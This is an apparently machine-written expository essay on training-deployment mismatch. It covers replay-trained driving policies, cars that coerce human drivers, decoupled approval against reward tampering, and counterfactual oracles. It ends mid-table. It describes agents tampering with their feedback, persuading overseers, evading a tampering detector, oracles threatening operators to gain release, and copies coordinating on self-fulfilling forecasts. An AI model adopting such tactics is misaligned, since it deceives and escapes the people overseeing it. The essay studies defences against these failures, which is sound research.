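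But the rivals also learned from recorded data, so the table doesn't compare replay with reactive training. DriveMLP differs from them because it practised driving in simulation and had to recover from its own mistakes, while they learned to copy a human driver's next moves in recorded scenes. When Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network only to copy human driving, it scored 53.64 in replayed traffic and 32.36 in reactive traffic. The practice seems to matter a great deal. We can't tell from this experiment whether practice among reactive cars would have worked even better, because DriveMLP's reward makes sense only in replay.

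At each step the reward is

r = α₃ · exp(−α₁ · d/(k + ε)) + (1 − α₃) · exp(−α₂ · |Δv|)

where d is the distance between the car and the place where the human driver was at that moment, and Δv is the difference between their speeds. The quantity k is how far the human moved in the last step, which allows larger errors at higher speed. The α values are fixed weights, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids dividing by zero when the human is standing still. A car that drives exactly as the human did earns 1 point per step.

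Suppose the human in the recording waited at a junction for a van to pass and then turned. The trained car gets there a second earlier, and a reactive van slows to let it go. Turning is now sensible, but the reward would penalise the car for it because the human in the recording waited. Once other drivers respond to the car, nobody knows what the human would have done, so the recorded path is no longer a standard of good driving. For this reason, Canevaro and colleagues say that their reward is not well defined in reactive traffic.

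The same reward gives the car nothing for reaching its destination before the human did. The car therefore gains nothing by bullying other cars, because they will not move aside and it would get no extra reward if they did. So DriveMLP's good behavior doesn't prove that replay would restrain a car with a strong reward for speed.

### What replay gets wrong

Replay also limits the car to learning near the recorded path. Canevaro and colleagues end a training run with a fixed penalty when the car leaves the road, touches anything or strays too far from the human's route, since beyond that point the recorded traffic no longer fits the scene. The car never learns what happens when it makes a different choice and other road users adjust to it.

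Even small departures from the recorded drive can cause collisions that a real driver would avoid. If the trained car brakes for a pedestrian half a second before the human did, the car behind it keeps its recorded speed and may hit it. nuPlan and BehaviorBench reduce this problem by counting only collisions for which the tested car is at fault, but DriveMLP's training ended the run and applied the penalty after any contact. A car trained this way can learn to brake no harder than the original driver did, just to keep the recorded car behind from hitting it.

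Drivers joining a busy motorway often have to negotiate by edging towards the lane before anyone makes room. In replay no one ever makes room in response, but the car seldom needs them to, because the original driver got in and the gap is part of the recording. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that replay encourages a car to wait passively for a gap that is certain to appear. On a real slip road the gap may not appear, and the car is then stuck, an example of the freezing robot problem. Canevaro and colleagues list missed gaps among DriveMLP's typical failures, along with late braking and overshot turns.

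### The choice of reactive traffic changes the result

It is tempting to measure the deployment mismatch by testing a replay-trained car in reactive traffic and reading off the drop. The answer depends heavily on which reactive traffic. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a model trained on recorded driving, which controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car and leaves the rest on replay. They then scored the same planners in both kinds of traffic. These are the results on a set of difficult scenes:

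| Driver being tested | Among IDM cars | Among learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner, trained by imitation | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| The human's recorded drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The ranking of the two planners reverses. PDM-Closed chooses among candidate plans built with the IDM rule, so in the original benchmark it was driving among cars that behaved much as it did. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from oversimplified traffic.

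In the last row, the human drive on which each scene is based scored below a rule-based planner among IDM cars. That is partly an artefact, because the human's car was also on replay and couldn't adapt when the IDM cars departed from the recording. Still, the 17-point gap shows how far IDM traffic drifts from what real drivers did. The learned cars are also biased, because they resemble the recordings, which probably helps any planner that imitates those recordings. DriveMLP scored 86.51 among IDM cars, and its score could be several points higher or lower among learned ones.

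### Mixing replayed and reactive cars

Yadav and Meisen tried a compromise in which, on average, half the surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements and half respond to the car being trained. A learned model controls the responsive vehicles, using roughly where each one was heading in the recording, so they can slow down or move over and still head there.

Training on the mixture gave slightly better results at most settings. When the car updated its plan once a second, it collided in 2.24% of six-second runs after training on replay, 2.10% after training among reactive cars and 2.00% after training on the mixture. These differences are about the size of the variation between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The timing of the collisions is more informative. Training among reactive cars cut collisions in the first second by more than 23% compared with replay, while replay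 gave better results in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated drivers become passive or drift off course during a run, whereas recorded drivers stay as assertive as they were on the road.

Their car always learned by imitating the human's recorded path, so it had nothing to gain from pushing. They tested it only among replayed vehicles, which cannot respond, so the test could not show whether it would push. The mixture's effect on coercion is therefore untested, though the arithmetic is encouraging. If half the traffic cannot respond, a car that forces its way in front of vehicles at random will hit them far more often than the rate of about 4% at which pushing stopped being worthwhile in the doorway example. The protection weakens if the car can tell which vehicles are responding to it, as it does with the robot that estimates who will give way.

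### Planning to change what drivers do

Some roboticists reject the premise that a car should leave other drivers' behaviour out of its plans. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that a car affects the people around it whether or not its designers take this into account, and that a car which merely predicts other drivers and keeps out of their way becomes defensive and hard to read. Their car picks its actions by solving one optimisation inside another:

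u_R = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H(x, u_R)), where u_H(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

In the formula, x is the state of the road, u_R is the car's actions and u_H is the human's. R_H is a reward function for the human, estimated from recorded driving, and R_R is the car's own. The formula deliberately includes the car's influence on the human. For each manoeuvre it considers, the car predicts the human response that would maximise R_H, then chooses the manoeuvre that gives the highest R_R given that response.

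Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the effect with a lane change. A car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, but if it predicts that the human will brake, it merges in front. Their planner also blocked two lanes to send a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. A user study suggested that people responded as intended.

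The last of these manoeuvres is the best argument for the approach. Reversing a little signals that the other driver can go first, without inconveniencing them, and clears up a confusion that might have held up both cars. Training on replay would never teach this, because the recorded driver goes at the recorded time whatever the car does.

Later work uses the same method for goals the driver may not share. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, have self-driving cars nudge human drivers into other lanes or positions so that the self-driving cars can group together and follow each other closely. In their model, the best arrangement of vehicles at most doubles a road's capacity compared with the worst allocation of cars to lanes. They acknowledge that such planning can implicitly "manipulate" what drivers do. "Coerce" is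 often more accurate, because a car that brakes in front of someone changes their options rather than their beliefs.

Wang and colleagues go further and have the car first experiment on the driver behind it, varying its own speed to estimate how fast they want to go. After 50 seconds its estimate was 23.56 metres per second, against a true value of 25. A car that only observed estimated 19.86, close to the speed it was imposing on the driver. If the estimate is above a threshold, the car slows down and blocks the driver until they change lanes. This is meant to help the driver, who ends up in a faster lane. But the driver in these trials was an IDM car, which can't resent being blocked, brake too late or take a risk to get past.

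### Where assertiveness ends

A car that never influences anyone may be unable to merge, and a car free to use every reaction it can predict will cut people off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed the second problem as planners of Sadigh's type improved, and proposed charging the car for the inconvenience it causes. They add to the car's costs the term

λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

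where C_H is what the encounter costs the human driver in safety, speed, comfort and progress, C_alt is what it would have cost them in some alternative course of events, and λ sets how much the car cares. The car pays for making the driver worse off than in the alternative but earns nothing for making them better off.

In simulation, a car without the courtesy term merged into a small gap and made the human brake. As the term's weight, λ, rose, the car left more room, until the human could keep a steady speed. When the human was approaching faster, the courteous car merged behind. Sun and colleagues found that adding the term to a model of human drivers brought its predictions closer to recorded motorway driving. People evidently give some weight to the trouble they cause others, and designers could estimate λ from that weight.

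The alternative is a baseline, as defined earlier, and the choice of baseline decides who gives way. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as it was. They applied each to a human driver waiting to turn right onto a road as the self-driving car approached along it from the left. Under either of the first two baselines, the courteous car slowed down and let the human go. Under the third it drove on, since the human would have had to wait anyway. Ordinary priority rules would support the third result here, but not in every situation. Under the same baseline, a car already forcing its way into a lane could carry on as if it owed the other driver no courtesy.

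A more robust way to distinguish a request from coercion is to check what the car does if the other driver refuses. Edging towards a lane is a request if the car will drop back when nobody makes room, because the other driver can safely keep their speed. It becomes coercion, in the broad sense, once only the other driver's braking can prevent a crash. Replay can test this directly, even for cars trained among reactive traffic, because replayed drivers never make room in response to the car. If the car starts to merge and withdraws when nobody makes room, it was making a request. A car could still pass this test by withdrawing only at the last moment, after it would have frightened a real driver, so the test also needs a limit on how close the car may come before withdrawing.

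## Decoupled approval: judging an action other than the one taken

Replacing people with recordings does not work for an agent that learns from people's judgements. Someone has to know enough about the agent's work to judge it, and the agent can usually influence that person.

In decoupled approval, the overseer gives feedback on an action other than the one the agent took, and training adjusts only the judged action. An action that inflates the overseer's reports therefore gains nothing from doing so, provided it inflates reports about every action equally.

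### Why the agent can reach its own feedback

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, addresses the problem of agents tampering with their feedback, which standard reinforcement learning assumes cannot happen. Most simulators compute the reward outside the simulated world, where the agent cannot change it. An assistant on someone's computer has no such barrier between itself and its feedback. If it learns from satisfaction ratings stored in a file, it can edit the file or influence the user who gives the ratings.

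*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that gets its user to depend on addictive games. The user's wants become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings rise. The same problem can arise when the feedback comes from instruments. In another of the paper's examples, an agent managing an economy finds ways to influence the surveys, so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not change.

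Engineers can sometimes isolate the feedback, such as by keeping a robot physically away from the machines that compute its reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that isolation gets harder the more the task involves the overseer. A robot that moves boxes may never affect the person scoring it, but an assistant that talks to its overseer all day can hardly avoid doing so. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

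### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Decoupled approval grew out of the *approval-directed* agent, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. This limits the agent to strategies whose merits the overseer can recognise.

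The overseer can also reject a plan to manipulate them before the agent carries it out. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, takes this point from the researcher Abram Demski. A plan to brainwash the overseer would please the brainwashed overseer, but the agent has to satisfy the overseer as they are now. Byrnes compares this to a person who is proud of being honest because someone they admire values honesty. That person is reluctant to trick their idol into thinking them honest because the idol they imagine while planning the trick already disapproves, even if the trick might win praise later.

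An agent that learns by trial and error usually acts before the overseer rates the action, and by then the action may have changed the overseer or the record of the rating. The agent could instead describe each action and wait for a rating before taking it. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval and consider it impractical, since a person would have to answer before every step. Decoupling gives similar protection and lets the overseer answer later.

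The earlier *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separated feedback from action more completely, by considering feedback about situations other than the one the agent is in. Uesato and colleagues keep the agent's current situation and vary only the action, so the overseer spends their time on situations the agent meets.

### The algorithm

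The simplest version adapts a standard method called policy gradients. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, which fix the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, and separately draws a *query* k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to a new state.
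4. The overseer judges how good k would have been in s. The agent receives a report d of this judgement, which a may have corrupted.
5. The training program changes the policy: θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ must move to make k more likely. The action a affects the last step only through d. The two draws sometimes produce the same action by chance, which does no harm. If they always did, this would be ordinary training on approval.

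Each update uses only the report about that one query, with no credit from later steps. This *myopic optimisation* closes a second influence path, in which the agent acts now to corrupt its feedback later. The agent can still act sensibly over the long run, because approval includes the overseer's view of an action's later consequences.

### Why the corruption cancels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that no agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about what form the corruption takes. They imagine a robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be false, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the false one, and the robot cannot tell from its observations which reward to trust.

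Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the report whatever the query. Write δ(s, k) for the overseer's true approval of k and c for the amount added, so that d = δ(s, k) + c. The amount c can depend on the action the agent took, can be enormous, and can persist for many steps. It cannot depend on k. The average update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

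The last term splits into two separate averages because the agent draws a and k independently, so c has no connection with k. The second of those averages is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely must make others less likely. Adding the same bonus for every query therefore does not change the policy on average, and the average update is the same as it would have been without corruption.

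In ordinary training, the agent asks the overseer to judge the action it took. The feedback is therefore most corrupted when the overseer is judging a tampering action. The corruption can't be averaged separately from the action being judged, so tampering receives extra approval.

The proof concerns the average direction of each update. It does not show that a large neural network will learn the best policy, and researchers can rarely prove that for any training method.

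### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either work honestly or tamper. The overseer's approval is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the approval reported to the agent in that step, whichever action the report is about. Under ordinary training, the report is about the action taken, so the agent receives 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering. Training therefore favours tampering by nine points, even though the overseer prefers honest work by one.

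Now suppose training is decoupled and the agent is equally likely to tamper or work honestly. The four combinations below are then equally common. The last column shows each one's push on the log-odds of tampering. The push is half the report if the overseer judged tampering, and minus half the report if they judged honest work.

| Action taken | Action judged | Report | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
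| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 |

The average push is −0.25, so the agent learns to work honestly. Ordinary training produces only the first and last rows, and its average push is +2.25. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average push is 9p(1 − p) under ordinary training and −p(1 − p) under decoupled training. Decoupled training therefore reduces tampering on average, however often the agent tampers at the start.

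The table also shows that corruption makes individual updates noisy. Single updates of −5.5 and +5 are about 20 times the size of the average push the agent needs to estimate. With this simple algorithm and these numbers, the agent needs about 220 times as many judgements to estimate that average as accurately as it would without corruption. The corruption cancels only over many steps, and larger corruption takes longer to cancel.

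Uesato and colleagues simulated essentially this example 100 times from random starting points. Decoupled policy gradients favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 95 of the runs. The same algorithm without decoupling did so in none. In the other five decoupled runs, the agent started out so strongly inclined to tamper that it hardly ever tried the honest action.

Drawing the query separately is not always enough with a second algorithm, Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. While tampering has the higher estimate, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. So it updates its estimate for tampering mostly during periods when the reports are inflated, even though the query and the action are independent at any single step. Uesato and colleagues correct for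 this by making each update smaller when the agent was likely to ask about that action. The agent favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, and in 15 of 100 without it.

### Collecting apples beside movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to test for tampering. The agent's feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor, and no protected channel carries the rewards. The agent can push the blocks or carry them off like any other object, which changes its feedback. Moving one block corrupts a single feedback value, while moving the other shifts every value from then on.

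In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects apples in a large room. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the overseer had written.

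The table gives averages over 5,000 evaluation episodes, from two random seeds for most agents. The return counts the true value of the apples, regardless of what the blocks showed.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
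| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate measures accidents, such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate, as one would expect from an agent that has no incentive to tamper but can still do so by mistake. Decoupled Q-learning's higher rate may mean that its correction works less well with a neural network than with a small table of estimates, though Uesato and colleagues leave other explanations open.

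Most of the improvement over standard training came from training on approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained on approval alone did not seek out the blocks, because training gave them no credit for setting up a later opportunity. They tampered when their route to the apples happened to pass one. Decoupling therefore matters most where agents encounter opportunities to tamper during ordinary work. There are few in the apple room, but an assistant that talks with its overseer every day has one in almost every exchange.

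Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising the standard agent whenever a trained detector judged that it was tampering, but the agent learned to evade the detector and still tampered in 84% of episodes. An agent trained with such a penalty can still gain from undetected tampering, whereas decoupling is meant to remove the gain from all tampering, detected or not.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the work in his Alignment Newsletter in late 2020 and liked how little the method requires of the overseer. If an assistant proposes rewriting its file of ratings, the overseer only has to see that this would not help the user, without working out that it would also corrupt the training.

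Two seeds are too few to say much about differences of a few points, although tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between seeds for every agent except those trained by standard reinforcement learning. The experiment also involved no people, which is a more serious limitation for a method meant to protect them. The overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. The agent could corrupt this network's reports but could not change its judgments, as it might change a person's by flattering, tiring or persuading them.

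Shah raised another limit, which is that withholding reinforcement comes too late if a single act of tampering does lasting damage. An agent that learns by exploring may have to tamper once before training can respond. In REALab the damage doesn't last, because the environment puts the blocks back at the start of every episode, so the agent can tamper, gain nothing, and become no more likely to do it again.

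### What the overseer has to supply

With ordinary feedback, an overseer can watch what happened before rating it, but in decoupled approval they usually have to rate an action the agent didn't take. They must imagine how the world would have changed if the agent had done k, even though they may have just watched it do a. Uesato and colleagues expect this to make good feedback harder to give.

How hard an action is to judge depends on its size. Few people could judge a single command to a robot's motor, but most could judge a proposal to go to a particular place. However, an instruction that takes a thousand small steps to carry out can contain a whole act of tampering, and approval alone does nothing about tampering that begins and ends within one action. Decoupling is therefore most needed for the actions that people can judge most easily.

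The overseer must also supply the foresight, because the theory assumes that approval is accurate enough for an agent that always picks the most approved action to do well in the long run. This was nearly true in REALab because the artificial overseer had already mastered the task. A human overseer who cannot see why a surprising move would eventually help will not approve it, so the agent will not learn it. Byrnes raises the same problem for approval-directed agents meant to invent new technology, because the overseer may not even understand the terms in which the agent states its plan. He also doubts that people could judge enough plans themselves. A model trained to imitate the overseer would have to judge most of them, and nobody knows how reliable it would be where its judgments differed from that person's.

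Good foresight also has to account for the agent's current skill. An overseer may approve a risky shortcut because an expert would finish it safely, even though a half-trained agent would fail partway through. Ideally the overseer would rate each action by what this agent is likely to do next, and revise the ratings as the agent improves. Uesato and colleagues note that people may find this unnatural. Their own artificial overseer instead rated actions as though a fully trained agent would take over afterwards.

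Overseers can also be misled by the consequences they imagine. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, recalls an objection by Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the decoupled approval paper. An agent is writing a book that is heading towards propaganda for AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest, and approves the paragraph anyway, because the imagined book has won them over or because they expect it to sell. Training then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though it optimizes only one step at a time. Decoupling does not prevent this, because the overseer's mistake is in judging the query itself.

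The REALab agents also used a lot of feedback. They trained for about 100 million steps, with a judgement at each, which would take one person more than three years at one judgement a second without a break. Uesato and colleagues did not try to reduce this amount, and they cite other approval-based methods that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But those methods did not have to average out corruption, so a decoupled version would probably need more.

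The deployment mismatch here is the difference between what the overseer expected an action to lead to and what happens when the agent takes it. Developers could estimate this by having the agent carry out a random sample of the queried actions after the overseer has judged them, and measuring the results in a way the agent cannot easily affect. In REALab the total loss was small. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients earned 13.7 points, compared with 14.8 for agents trained with secure rewards, and part of that gap may come from the different learning algorithms.

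### When an action wins approval for itself

The proof assumes that corruption raises every report by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise reports about themselves more than reports about other actions. A compliment that puts the overseer in a good mood may raise all their ratings equally, in which case the increase cancels out. But an argument that convinces the overseer that the agent ought to persuade people raises only their rating of persuasion.

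In a slightly modified version of the worked example, honest work has an approval of 1 and persuasion has an approval of 0. An overseer who has been persuaded still gives honest work 1 but gives persuasion 10. If the overseer makes a share q of their judgements while persuaded, the average report is 1 for honest work and 10q for persuasion. Decoupled training therefore reinforces persuasion once q exceeds 0.1.

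If the persuasion wears off after every step, q is how often the agent persuades. An agent that starts out persuading 5% of the time learns to do it less, and one that starts at 20% learns to do it more. This is still better than ordinary training, which would reinforce persuasion at any starting rate. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind is possible when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. They also suggest this as one reason decoupling worked in REALab, which does not strictly satisfy their assumption.

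The threshold is less reassuring for people than for blocks on a floor, for two reasons. First, it falls as the agent becomes more persuasive. If a persuaded overseer gave persuasion 100 points, the agent would only have to persuade them 1% of the time. Second, people often stay persuaded. One lasting success can bring q close to 1, after which the overseer gives the inflated answer to nearly every question about persuasion, even if the agent has hardly ever tried it.

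This corruption is dangerous more because it favours tampering than because of its size or duration. Suppose tampering replaces every report with a 10, whatever the query. If the effect lasts one step, decoupled training still favours honest work, because the reports remain truthful on all the steps without tampering. If it lasts forever, the reports no longer distinguish between actions and the agent stops learning. This is a serious failure, but training does not push the agent towards more tampering.

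Data from decoupled training can also reveal whether the assumption holds. In a given state, the overseer's true opinion of a queried action k should not depend on which action the agent took. If reports about k are higher after one action than after another, the first action is probably corrupting them. The increase will cancel out if it is about equal for all queries, but not if it is concentrated on queries about the action taken. In practice, the comparison would need many similar situations, and it would miss corruption that had already affected every judgement in the sample.

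### Little evidence from language models

Researchers have published little on decoupled approval for language models, even in 2025 and 2026. *MONA* (2025) describes the closest method. Like decoupled approval, it trains the model to maximize only the immediate reward, which reflects an overseer's prediction of where a step will lead, but the overseer judges the step the model took.

Decoupled approval can be applied to a chatbot by having the model write two replies to the same message, showing the user one, and having an overseer rate the other. If the reply the user saw charms or misleads them, this doesn't affect the rating, as long as the overseer is someone else or has not read that reply. But the overseer can still be persuaded by the reply they are rating, because they have to read it. They could judge a command that would alter a log file without running it, but judging a persuasive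 paragraph exposes them to its persuasion. With text, asking about an action is nearly the same as taking it, so self-favouring corruption is the normal case.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related failure in training on human feedback. A model's bias, such as promoting a brand, can appear in the same replies as qualities that raters want, and training then reinforces both. This does not require the model to detect that it is being trained. Showing the user a different reply would not help either, because raters prefer the biased reply itself.

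Decoupling is more promising for language models that act as agents, because running a command is clearly different from reading it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides a setting where researchers could test this. Iteturns small grid-based safety puzzles into text and scores models on the reward they can see and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In a tomato-watering puzzle, GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, earned 13.26 points of visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden measure, which suggests that it was exploiting flaws in what it observed. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward tended to widen such gaps, and neither assigning credit more precisely to individual steps nor prompting the models to explore closed them.

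Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to exploration, arguing that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and settled on it before they discovered a safer one. Decoupled approval might help, because the overseer's judgement would replace the visible reward, and the model could not raise its approval by tampering. But the query, the action the overseer judges, comes from the same policy as the action taken, so if the policy never produces the safe strategy, the overseer will have no chance to approve it.

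## Counterfactual rewards: scoring an answer as if nobody had read it

Decoupled approval does little to stop persuasive text from influencing its judge, because the judge has to read it. Some answers need no human judge, such as a forecast of a company's earnings next year, which a program can compare with the published accounts. But people who read the forecast may act on it, and their actions can help make it come true. A system rewarded for accuracy can therefore increase its reward by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

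Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove that gain. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, and their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether the answer is hidden, perhaps one time in a hundred. If it is hidden, no person ever sees it, and a program stores it until the outcome is known and then scores it. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before they read the answer.

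### Why a self-fulfilling forecast earns nothing

The oracle's reward is

R = I_H · S(F, o)

Here H is the event that the draw hides the answer, and I_H is 1 if H occurs and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity being forecast, such as the company's profit, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports exactly what they expect. A common one is −(F − o)², the negative squared error.

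The average reward for answering o is

E[R | o] = P(H) · E[S(F, o) | H]

The answer cannot change P(H), because the draw is random. It also cannot change F in the cases that earn reward, because nobody has read it. The answer therefore cannot affect the reward through its readers, and the oracle does best by answering E[F | H], the value it expects F to have if its answer stays hidden.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast of 5% keeps customers calm and leaves the chance at 5%, but a forecast of 99% makes them rush to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 99%. The score is 1 − (F − o)², where o is the published forecast and F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

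| Forecast of failure | Average score if customers read it | Average score if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.069 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts does better by predicting failure and so starting the run, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a 5% risk. If only hidden forecasts count, that alarming forecast is nearly always badly wrong, because nobody reads it and it can't start a run. When 1% of forecasts are hidden, the honest forecast scores an average of 0.0095 per question and the alarming one 0.0007.

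Threats fail for the same reason. Suppose the oracle writes that it will ruin the bank unless the operators connect it to the internet. The operators read this only if the oracle has already received a reward of zero, so the threat cannot increase its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible message would persuade the operators to release the oracle, and the oracle still gains nothing by sending it. The argument requires that the oracle cannot tamper with the random draw or the scoring program, because an answer that corrupted the scoring program could earn reward even if no human read it.

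### What hiding costs

At a hiding rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes 1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000 questions on average, give or take about 3,000. At 50 questions a day, that is five and a half years. Users would read about 99,000 answers that aren't used to train the oracle. If 5% of the banks it is asked about fail, the scored answers would include only about 50 failures.

Hiding half of the answers would reduce the total to about 2,000 questions, but users would lose half of their answers. Developers could hide nearly all answers at first, when the answers are poor anyway, and hide fewer later. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the world model the system uses for planning. Users then lose no answers, but the accuracy depends on how well that model predicts what would happen without the answers.

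Hidden answers are also useful for training only if someone still finds out what the correct answer was. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work. Even when the oracle's answer stays hidden, someone has to test the treatment, or there is nothing to score the answer against.

### Second opinions and identical copies

People who lose an answer will be tempted to ask another oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle may anticipate it. The first oracle would then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's forecast, rather than what happens without any oracle's influence.

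Copies of the same system make the problem worse. Suppose two copies forecast the bank's failure and always give the same answer, and each forecast has a separate 1% chance of being hidden. When one forecast is hidden, customers still read the other 99% of the time. A forecast of 99% then earns the hidden copy an average of 0.981, compared with 0.953 for the honest forecast of 5%, even though the copies never communicate. If each copy treats the other's answer as fixed, neither has a reason to switch from 5% to 99%, but once both forecast 99%, neither gains by switching back.

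Using one draw for both copies fixes this, because customers then see either both forecasts or neither. The alarming forecast scores 0.069 again. Keeping separate draws and counting only the cases where both answers stay hidden would also work, but that happens once in 10,000 questions, so collecting 1,000 such cases would take 10 million questions. The shared draw also has to cover later forecasts about the same bank until the outcome is known. This is feasible within one organisation but much harder among competing companies whose oracles come from the same underlying model.

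Oracles might also divide a harmful message between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this risk for the *low-bandwidth oracle*, a different design that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. If operators trust messages of up to five bits but combine five-bit answers from two oracles, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend scoring the first oracle's answer and shutting that oracle down before running the second. Counterfactual oracles under a shared draw would gain nothing from such a message, since nobody reads either half in the cases that earn reward.

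### Learning what people would have wanted

The same idea can protect a reward function that an agent learns from people. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that uses the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent's real results still count, but they are judged by the standard people would have set without its interference.

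In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent visits. An ordinary reinforcement learner instead rewrites the reward function to make both objects valuable, and collects both. For the counterfactual agent, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds if it had followed this policy, so it collects diamonds.

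Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function it learns depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but not alter them. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible environment. The history h affects what the agent believes about μ, but it does not affect which reward function is right for a given μ.

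A learning process has a weaker property, being *unriggable*, if no policy changes the average of the reward functions the agent expects to learn. The agent cannot push its learning in a predictable direction, but it may still be able to manipulate it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is meant to earn reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it earns reward if the other side wins. The chance that a win for White earns the reward is 50% under either rule, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

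The counterfactual construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and therefore unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because the note doesn't change what would have been written.

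The construction was tested in a small simulated grid, where an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the banker's money earns 10 points if banking is the right career, reaching the doctor's stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer it would have heard by walking straight to its mother, which is treated as correct in the experiment. The table shows each agent's reward under the correct career.

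| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
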